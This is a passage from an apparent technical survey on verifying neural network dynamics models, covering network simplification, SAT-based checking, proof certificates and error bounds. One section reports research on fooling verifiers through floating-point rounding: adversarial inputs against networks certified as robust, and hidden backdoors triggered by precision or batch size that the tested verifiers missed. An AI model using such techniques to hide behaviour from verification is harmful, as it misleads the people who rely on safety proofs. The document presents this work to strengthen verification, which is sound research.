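Either penalty could be applied to a dynamics model by drawing a box around each recorded state and replacing the classification error with the prediction error. The region needs to be chosen carefully, though, because if every ReLU is decided throughout a region, the network is linear there. A linear model is adequate for the draining tanks but not for a pendulum swinging over its full range. With a grid of cells, the penalty can discourage switching within each cell while still allowing different ReLUs to be active in different cells. For bounded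 model checking, the training boxes should be about as wide as the verifier's bounds at later steps, or the ReLUs may become undecided again after a few steps.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a proof about a retrained network doesn't apply to the original. A user who retrains a model therefore has to deploy the retrained version or prove how closely it matches the original. The paper's method looks for decided neurons during verification, without retraining the network.

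### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantization shrinks the circuits that encode a network exactly. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 one-bit products, compared with 64 for two 8-bit numbers. Classifiers often tolerate the rounding because their answer changes only if a different score becomes the highest. A dynamics model has to predict the numbers themselves, and rounding can erase small changes in them.

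Suppose a model has exact weights for the tank that loses 2% of its water per step, but stores the level as one of 256 values between 0 and 1. The values are 1/255 apart, so rounding cancels any change smaller than half that gap, or about 0.002. Below a level of about 0.1, a 2% loss is too small to survive rounding, and the modelled tank stops draining. A model checker could then prove that the tank never empties. If the model predicts ten steps at a time, the tank drains to about 0.01 before it stops, but the check skips the states in between.

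### Binarized networks trained for a SAT solver

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the network and the solver. The network's weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its activations are 0 or 1, so each neuron compares a count of true inputs with a limit b. In one form, after inputs with weight −1 are negated, the output y is true exactly when at most b of the n inputs are true. Logicians call this a cardinality constraint.

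Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each constraint whole instead of translating it into thousands of clauses. It counts the inputs already known to be true or false. Once more than b are true, it sets y to false, and once n − b are false, it sets y to true. If y is true and b inputs are already true, it sets the rest to false. MiniSatCS had a lower average solving time than the general solvers MiniSat, Z3 and RoundingSat in every comparison, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100.

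The first change to training, BinMask, determines which weights become zero. The usual method zeroes every weight below a threshold, which tends to leave the early convolutional layers dense. BinMask gives each weight a separate switch that training adjusts independently of the weight's sign. On a small digit-recognition network, the threshold method set 81% of all weights to zero, but only 16% in the first layer. BinMask reached 84% overall and 91% in the first layer. Average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

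This wasn't enough for a larger network, so Jia and Rinard also penalized limits above 5. With a low limit, a few true inputs are enough to settle a neuron's output. The table gives results for networks trained to withstand large pixel changes. Solving times are averaged over 40 images, with a timeout of one hour per image.

| Penalty strength | Digits: average limit | Digits: time | Digits: accuracy | Photographs: average limit | Photographs: time | Photographs: accuracy |
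|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

On the photographs, the weakest penalty gave nearly all of the speedup, and stronger ones mostly just lowered accuracy. The training also matters more than the solver. On the digit network, ordinary MiniSat needed 0.24 seconds with the strongest penalty, while MiniSatCS timed out on 65% of the images without the penalty.

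Binarized networks are hard to train because their step function has zero slope almost everywhere. Jia and Rinard used the slope of a smooth curve instead, and adjusted its steepness so that gradient search found as many misclassified images as possible for training. In the last ten training passes, they added counterexamples from MiniSatCS for images where gradient search had found none. On the photographs, these changes raised the share proved robust from 11.13% to 22.55%, while accuracy stayed at about 35%.

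They then compared their networks with the real-valued networks of Xiao and colleagues. These are the results for the smaller of two architectures, where the times include building the formula:

| Task and largest pixel change | Binarized: time | Binarized: accuracy | Binarized: proved robust | Real-valued: time | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.016 s | 97.44% | 89.29% | 5.47 s | 98.68% | 94.33% |
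| Digits, 0.3 | 0.015 s | 94.31% | 66.42% | 7.12 s | 97.33% | 80.68% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 0.027 s | 46.58% | 26.13% | 66.08 s | 61.12% | 45.93% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 0.033 s | 37.75% | 18.93% | 60.67 s | 40.45% | 20.27% |

Checking the binarized networks was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than checking the real-valued ones, though the real-valued times come from the earlier publication, which used a different machine. Jia and Rinard call the proved robustness comparable in most cases. That description is too favorable for the small binarized networks, whose proved robustness was 14 and 20 percentage points lower in two of the four tests. With the larger architecture, the binarized networks had higher proved robustness for the larger pixel changes on both tasks. On the digits, this was partly because the real-valued verifier timed out on 24% of the images.

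Low limits should help other techniques too. A decision diagram doesn't need to track the exact count above the limit, so a neuron with a limit of 3 has only five cases to distinguish. Eight such neurons have at most 390,625 combinations, compared with about 4.6 × 10^13 for eight unrestricted neurons after 50 of their 100 inputs. IC3 could also generalize better, because four true inputs are enough to force the output of a neuron with a limit of 3 to false. Jia and Rinard tested neither technique, and all their networks are image classifiers, though they mention earlier work that uses binarized networks as learned transition models for planning.

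### Results on learned dynamics models

*Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) removes ReLUs from dynamics models so that a mixed-integer solver can plan with the models. Each ReLU can stay, become a plain weighted sum or become zero. Training adjusts a probability for each option along with the weights, and penalizes the expected number of ReLUs that stay. The method then fixes the replacements with the highest probabilities and repeats the process with a smaller allowance of ReLUs.

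On a two-variable system with four linear pieces, this reduced the network from 576 ReLUs to 2 with almost no prediction error. Over ten steps, the smaller network has at most 2^20 (about a million) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, instead of 2^5760. In simulations of pushing objects, sorting them and shaping a rope, prediction error rose only slightly as the number of ReLUs fell. The solver found better plans than random sampling did, and models of intermediate size often gave the best control.

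Liu and colleagues did not prove safety. They took the bounds on each ReLU's input from recorded data, and a state outside the recordings can exceed those bounds. A solver that relied on them could therefore miss a path to a bad state, so a safety proof would need bounds computed for the whole region.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* trains models for tight bounds directly. The program computes a box of reachable states at every step of a predicted path and adds up the widths of all the boxes to get V. It then minimizes

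prediction error + λ·log(1 + V)

where λ sets the importance of tight boxes. Training starts with single steps and gradually moves to longer paths, because the boxes can become enormous early on. This helps bounded model checking and any method that computes transitions between cells. On the block-pushing and quadrotor tasks, the reachable sets were much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse, but the comparison appears only in plots. For the quadrotor's dynamics model, the computed sets typically had 1.3 times the volume of sets estimated by dense sampling, and 1.9 times on paths five times as long.

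### Replacing a large network with a smaller one

Another option is to keep the original network unchanged and check a smaller one that provably stays close to it. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does this with neural abstractions, in which a network N stays within ε of a reference f throughout a region. The reference can be a set of known equations or a large network. Earlier neural abstractions relied on an SMT solver to prove the bound, which limited network size.

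The new method divides the region into boxes and approximates f in each box by a linear function, using the value f(c) and the slopes J at the centre c. A bound on the curvature of f gives limits r_min and r_max on the approximation error. For each output, a network verifier then looks for a state x in the box that satisfies one of two inequalities:

f(c) + J·(x − c) + r_max − N(x) ≥ ε

N(x) − f(c) − J·(x − c) − r_min ≥ ε

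If the verifier finds no point x in the box where f(x) and N(x) could differ by more than ε, the bound holds in that box. If it finds one, the program computes f(x) and N(x) directly. If they differ by more than ε, the bound fails. Otherwise, the linear approximation is too loose and the program splits the box.

Splitting works well because the approximation error shrinks with the square of the box's width. For f(x) = x² on the box from 0 to 1, the linear approximation is x − 0.25 and the error is at most 0.25. Cutting the box in half reduces the error to at most 0.0625. The program handles each output separately and mainly splits the variables that cause the error, so outputs with linear equations need few boxes.

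Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks with three hidden layers of 64 units for ten systems with known equations. Certifying the network for the largest system, a spacecraft with five state inputs and two thrust inputs, took 94.5 seconds on a desktop computer. The SMT solver dReal failed to finish within an hour on eight of the ten. It took 459 seconds on a water tank, one of the two systems it finished, compared with 0.56 seconds for the new method.

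Mathiesen and colleagues also compressed a learned dynamics model of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They replaced a network of 4.2 million parameters with one of 66,947, a reduction of 98.4%. The curvature bound doesn't apply to a ReLU network, so they used bound propagation to obtain the linear approximations of the large network. The proof established ε = 0.6, which is 1% of each variable's range, but took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. Later queries can use the small network without repeating this work. But the small network still has 640 ReLUs, and they didn't check a safety property of it.

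Another of their tests shows why a low average error can't replace such a proof. A network trained to predict 50 steps of a two-variable system had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, but the verifier found two starting states where some predictions were off by more than 0.1. It certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes, so a user could still rely on the model in that part after proving that the system never starts in the remaining 0.97%.

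### Easier proofs about worse models

The main objection to these methods is that a model simplified for checking may predict the real system less accurately, which makes the proof easier but less relevant. The stalled tank is an extreme case, because the rounding removed the behaviour in question. A penalty on switching could similarly smooth out a rare event, such as a vehicle tipping over, if few recordings contain it. The small accuracy losses on dynamics models don't rule this out, since they are averages over typical paths. Good control results don't rule it out either, because a controller can measure the real state and correct a bad prediction, while a proof over many steps relies on the model throughout.

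The best way to handle the simplified model's error is to include a proved bound on it in the safety check, as with rounding errors. The user checks x' = N(x) + e for every error e of size up to ε in each variable, so a proof of safety also applies to the reference system. If the simplified model is too inaccurate, the check fails to prove safety.

The two tanks show how this can restore lost structure. The trained model, a' = 0.901a + 0.002b and b' = 0.899b, is neither symmetric nor separable. Simplifying it to a' = 0.9a and b' = 0.9b restores both properties and changes each tank's next level by at most 0.003 when the current levels are between 0 and 1. If the simpler model allows each tank a separate error of up to 0.003, the tanks remain interchangeable and independent, so the user can apply symmetry reduction or check one tank at a time. The invariant "both levels are at most 0.7" still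 holds, because the highest next level is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.003 = 0.633.

A verifier can compare a small network with a large one or with known equations, but not with a physical system known only from recordings. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) therefore adds a conservative estimate of the modelling error to the learned model before computing reachable states. If the large network is within δ of the real system and the small one is within ε of the large one, the check has to allow errors of up to δ + ε at each step. The verifier can prove the bound ε, but δ remains an estimate. This per-step bound does not by itself show how errors grow over many steps.

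### Choosing among the options

- If the user can retrain the model, penalizing and removing small weights is the best first step. It costs little accuracy and helps almost any solver.
- If undecided ReLUs are the bottleneck, the user can penalize or remove them in stages and keep the model from each stage. The one to check is the simplest whose error on unused recordings, including paths near the bad states, is still acceptable.
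- If decision diagrams are too wide, local wiring is worth trying before binarization, provided that the real system is local too.
- Binarization suits systems whose state already consists of bits, such as switches and alarms. For continuous states, the user should first compare the smallest change per step with the spacing between stored values.
- If the original network has to stay in use, a smaller network with a proved error bound is the safest replacement. It is realistic for a few state variables, but the 89 hours for three variables suggest that larger models will be difficult.

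Before spending days on such a proof, the user can add random errors of size ε to simulated paths of the small network. If any of these paths reaches a bad state, the safety check will fail, and the user needs a more accurate small network. A good target is an ε well below δ, because the error from the simplification is then small compared with the uncertainty about the real system.

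## Checking a claimed verification result

Suppose a supplier reports that a learned model with 20 state variables is safe, and that the proof covers more than 10^192 states. The number is correct, since 20 variables of 32 bits each can take 2^640 combinations of values. But the proof may have been easy, or it may describe a slightly different network, come from a faulty solver or depend on an assumption that doesn't hold in the real system. A reader can find most of these problems by asking five questions.

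### What does the number of states mean?

The number of reachable states is a fair measure of the work in explicit search, which visits them one at a time, but it is a poor measure for other methods. For example, if each of the 20 variables halves at every step, one interval calculation proves for all 10^192 states that no variable ever grows in magnitude.

A counter and a network with the same number of bits have the same number of states, but either can be harder to check. When the variable order puts each bit's current and next values side by side, the decision diagram for the transition relation has 12 internal nodes for a three-bit counter and 19 for the three-bit network. But the counter needs seven steps to get from 000 to 111, and every state the network can reach is within one step of its starting state.

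A counter and a network with 100 bits each have about 1.3 × 10^30 states. The counter's binary decision diagram has only 497 nodes because a single carry passes from bit to bit, while the diagram for a fully connected layer can have up to about 10^15 nodes at its middle level alone. But the counter takes 2^100 − 1 steps to run through its states, too many for any step-by-step search to finish, while the network may settle after a few steps.

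More informative figures depend on the method:

| Method | Figures to ask for |
|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | Largest number of nodes during the run, number of image steps |
| Bounded model checking | Number of steps, undecided ReLUs over all steps |
| Induction | k, undecided ReLUs in each query |
| Grid of cells | Number of state variables, cells, and transitions per cell |

### Does the proof describe the network that runs?

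Most neural network verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to construct adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust. They trained one classifier for digits and one for colour photographs, and checked both with MIPVerify, which relies on the commercial solver Gurobi.

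Their attack first darkened an image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, so that changing the brightness by about another one ten-millionth would have reversed the verdict. It then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label. Finally, it added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors made the network give a wrong answer. They tested 32 images on each of two classifiers, using five ways of computing each network in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including half of the 64 that used a fast but less accurate method for graphics cards.

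These images were deliberately at the edge of robustness, and ordinary inputs usually have a larger margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched around certified test images for three normally trained networks and found no violations at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added large constants to a hidden layer and subtracted their effect in the next, which changes almost nothing in real arithmetic but leaves rounding errors. On the altered photograph network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, even though the certifier was formally verified and calculated in exact fractions.

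Someone who supplies a network can also hide behaviour that depends on how the computer rounds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, inserted neurons that add and subtract huge numbers, so that their output depends on the precision or the order of addition. One such network correctly classified 98.11% of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies on a graphics card when the number of images processed together rose from one to ten. All ten verifier setups they tested missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the best hidden of the backdoors triggered by order, though this second backdoor never switched on in the eight environments they tried.

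Tools have only partly improved since Jia and Rinard's study. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and several others still assume that the network uses real arithmetic. Murray's own certifier bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and increases the required margin to match. With 32-bit networks, it kept at least 98.3% of its verified accuracy on four image models and 76.6% on a fifth. GPUPoly, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, kept between 1.3% and 70% on four of the five, even under a generous estimate. With 64-bit networks, neither tool lost any verified accuracy. These models are classifiers, but the same kind of bound could supply the rounding error η that a safety check of a dynamics model must allow for.

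Another approach is to verify the program code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1). It never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong about the code. Software verifiers can find such cases, but they rarely succeed on a whole network, as their poor results on NeuroCodeBench showed.

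The supplier should therefore state the precision, hardware, software library and batch size that the proof assumes. Integer networks avoid most of these difficulties, provided the verifier models the same integers and rounding.

### Can someone else check the answer?

A report of safety is harder to check than a reported violation, and several tools wrongly reported safety in the 2025 verification competition. Proving a verifier correct is rarely feasible because verifiers are large programs written for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that the verifier instead produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

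SAT solvers already do this. For each clause it learns, the solver records which earlier clauses imply it. An earlier section used a solver to show that only 111 can lead to 111 in the three-bit network. If the eight clauses listed there have the numbers 1 to 8, the log contains three lines:

- x1, from clauses 1 and 4
- x2, from clauses 3 and 6
- contradiction, from x1, x2 and clauses 7 and 8

To check the first line, the checker sets x1 to 0. Clause 1 then forces x2 to be 1, which violates clause 4. The checker never has to guess, so its work grows with the length of the log. LRAT, a widely used log format, includes these clause references. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking an LRAT log is now faster than solving the problem with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

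The checker can itself be proved correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built a verified checker that was as fast as a good unverified one on logs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, though it relies on an unverified compiler. A verified checker by Peter Lammich runs alongside the solver, which avoids storing the log. *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extends this live checking to many processors and to formulas that change between calls, as happens when bounded model checking raises the bound k.

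Checking a certificate can still be slow. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) covers 192 multiplier circuits, whose arithmetic resembles that of quantized networks. Producing certificates increased verification time by a median factor of 1.34, but checking them took a median of 13 times as long as producing them.

A valid log proves that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the network. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) addresses this with a tool for problems encoded in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The user proves in Lean that the encoding is correct, and the tool turns the solver's log into a Lean theorem. The tool took about 15 times as much processor time as Lammich's checker on one 276-megabyte log.

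In hardware model checking, an inductive invariant can serve as the certificate. The Hardware Model Checking Competition uses a slightly more general form, a second circuit called a witness. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes five SAT queries that validate the witness. Three check that every bad path in the original circuit would also give a bad path in the witness, and two check that the witness's property is inductive. In 2024, checking certificates added 34% to the total time of the winner, rIC3. The witnesses had on average 1.74 times as many gates as the original circuits.

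In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, an answer in the bit-level safety track counted only if its certificate or counterexample passed checking. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report 33 hours of checking for 900 hours of solving across this track and the liveness track, which didn't require certificates for proofs. Nine of 992 safety certificates were incorrect, as were 23 of 833 counterexamples. A certificate can take much longer to check than to find. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a problem that rIC3 solved in 14 minutes, while the solver MiniSat spent more than ten hours on a single validation query.

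Proofs from neural network verifiers are newer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added them to the verifier Marabou. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a ReLU into its two cases. Each leaf lists weights for its linear constraints, and the weighted sum of those constraints is a contradiction. For example, a leaf with y = x, x ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.6 gives 0.6 ≤ 0.5. If rounding made Marabou's result wrong, the sum is not a contradiction and the checker issues a warning.

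These trees can be exponentially large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues made them smaller by removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). Their best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program with its own rounding errors, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in a language that let them prove it correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024).

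Mixed-integer solvers need such checks too. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports nine cases, exposed by proof logs, where Gurobi wrongly declared a solution to an optimization problem optimal. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that network verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates. If a tool offers no proof, running the same query on a second verifier that uses a different method is a weaker but useful check.

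### Does the proof reach the real system?

Even a perfect proof about the network N covers the real system f only if the predictions stay close enough to reality. Let s_t be the real state after t steps, ŝ_t the predicted state and e_t the distance between them. Suppose that N's one-step error is at most ε at every state the real system visits. Suppose also that N has a Lipschitz constant of L, which means that one step never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor of L. Then

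e_(t+1) = ‖N(ŝ_t) − f(s_t)‖ ≤ ‖N(ŝ_t) − N(s_t)‖ + ‖N(s_t) − f(s_t)‖ ≤ L·e_t + ε

If both start in the same state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after T steps

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

If L = 1, the sum is simply εT. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| L | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
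| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

For L = 1.1, 1.1^50 is about 117.4, so the error bound after 50 steps is 0.01 × 116.4/0.1, or about 11.6. If the state variables lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes useless at step 26, when it exceeds 1. Making the network ten times as accurate postpones this to step 49. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) adds a term for an error in the starting state, which grows by a factor of L^T. A starting error of 0.01 would add about 1.2 to the bound after 50 steps.

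Like the derivation here, the one in *ATLAS* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which a verifier can bound. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real system's constant, so the one-step error has to stay below ε at the predicted states, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the argument to models that predict probabilities. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values of L above 1 are normal for chaotic systems and for robots that touch objects. That paper trains a model to predict many steps at once, which avoids the accumulation of error. However, the predictions leave out the states in between, which a safety property also covers.

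The bound is often far too pessimistic because it assumes that every step stretches the error as much as possible. Tracking each variable separately can give a much smaller bound. Take a model with position x and velocity v, where x' = 0.9x + 0.5v and v' = 0.9v. If distance means the largest difference in any variable, L is 1.4, and with ε = 0.01 the formula gives a bound of about 500,000 after 50 steps. But the velocity error can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the position error never exceeds (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, however long the system runs.

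Using a separate L for each region the path passes through also gives a tighter bound. An inductive invariant that still holds with an error of up to ε at each step avoids the accumulation.

All of these arguments need a proved ε, and measuring error on test data doesn't prove one. The measured error is usually an average, but the bound has to hold at every state the argument uses. The largest test error is more useful, but it still covers only the sampled states. If the error is at most ε at all of 10,000 independent test states, then with 95% confidence it exceeds ε at no more than about 0.03% of states drawn in the same way. The real system may still visit a state where the error exceeds ε, especially if it runs under a controller that didn't produce the test data.

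Proving an error bound ε requires either known equations for the real system or an assumption about how quickly its behaviour can change between measured states. Suppose every state lies within 0.001 of an exactly measured one, and the Lipschitz constants of the network and the real system add up to 2. The error is then at most 0.002 above the largest measured error. Measuring states this densely takes 250,000 measurements for two variables between 0 and 1, and about 1.6 × 10^16 for six.

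Without such a bound, the supplier should at least show how errors grow over many steps. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) does this by feeding predictions back into the model and comparing them with the recorded path at each step. A user can extend this test to as many steps as the safety claim covers and report the largest error as well as the average.

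### Which assumptions came from the user?

A verifier takes the user's assumptions as given, so a certificate doesn't show whether those assumptions are true. In hardware model checking, for example, the definition of a witness circuit explicitly includes the user's constraints, and the proof covers only paths on which all the constraints hold.

A small change in an assumption can reverse a verification result. Suppose a tank's level a follows a' = 0.9a + u, where u is the inflow per step, and levels of 0.7 or more are unsafe. If the level starts at or below 0.5 and u never exceeds 0.05, the level stays at or below 0.5 forever. If u can be 0.08, the level can climb past 0.7 towards 0.8. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on the real valve's maximum inflow.

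The assumptions most worth asking about are:

- **Starting states, actions and disturbances:** The ranges should come from the real system's limits, not just from the smallest and largest values in the recordings.
- **Bad states:** The definition should include a margin for prediction error. It should also allow for what happens between steps, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second.
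- **Symmetries and independent actions:** A solver should have proved them or bounded the error, because some tools accept the user's symmetries unchecked.
- **Invariants and restricted regions:** If the proof assumes that the system stays within a certain set of states, that assumption needs its own proof.
- **Bounds inside the network:** Bounds on a ReLU's input have to hold throughout the region, not just on the recorded data.

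A user can test many of these assumptions by logging the real system and counting how often it breaks them. The proof doesn't cover a run that breaks an assumption, so a monitor that checks the assumptions during operation can warn the operator as soon as the proof stops applying.
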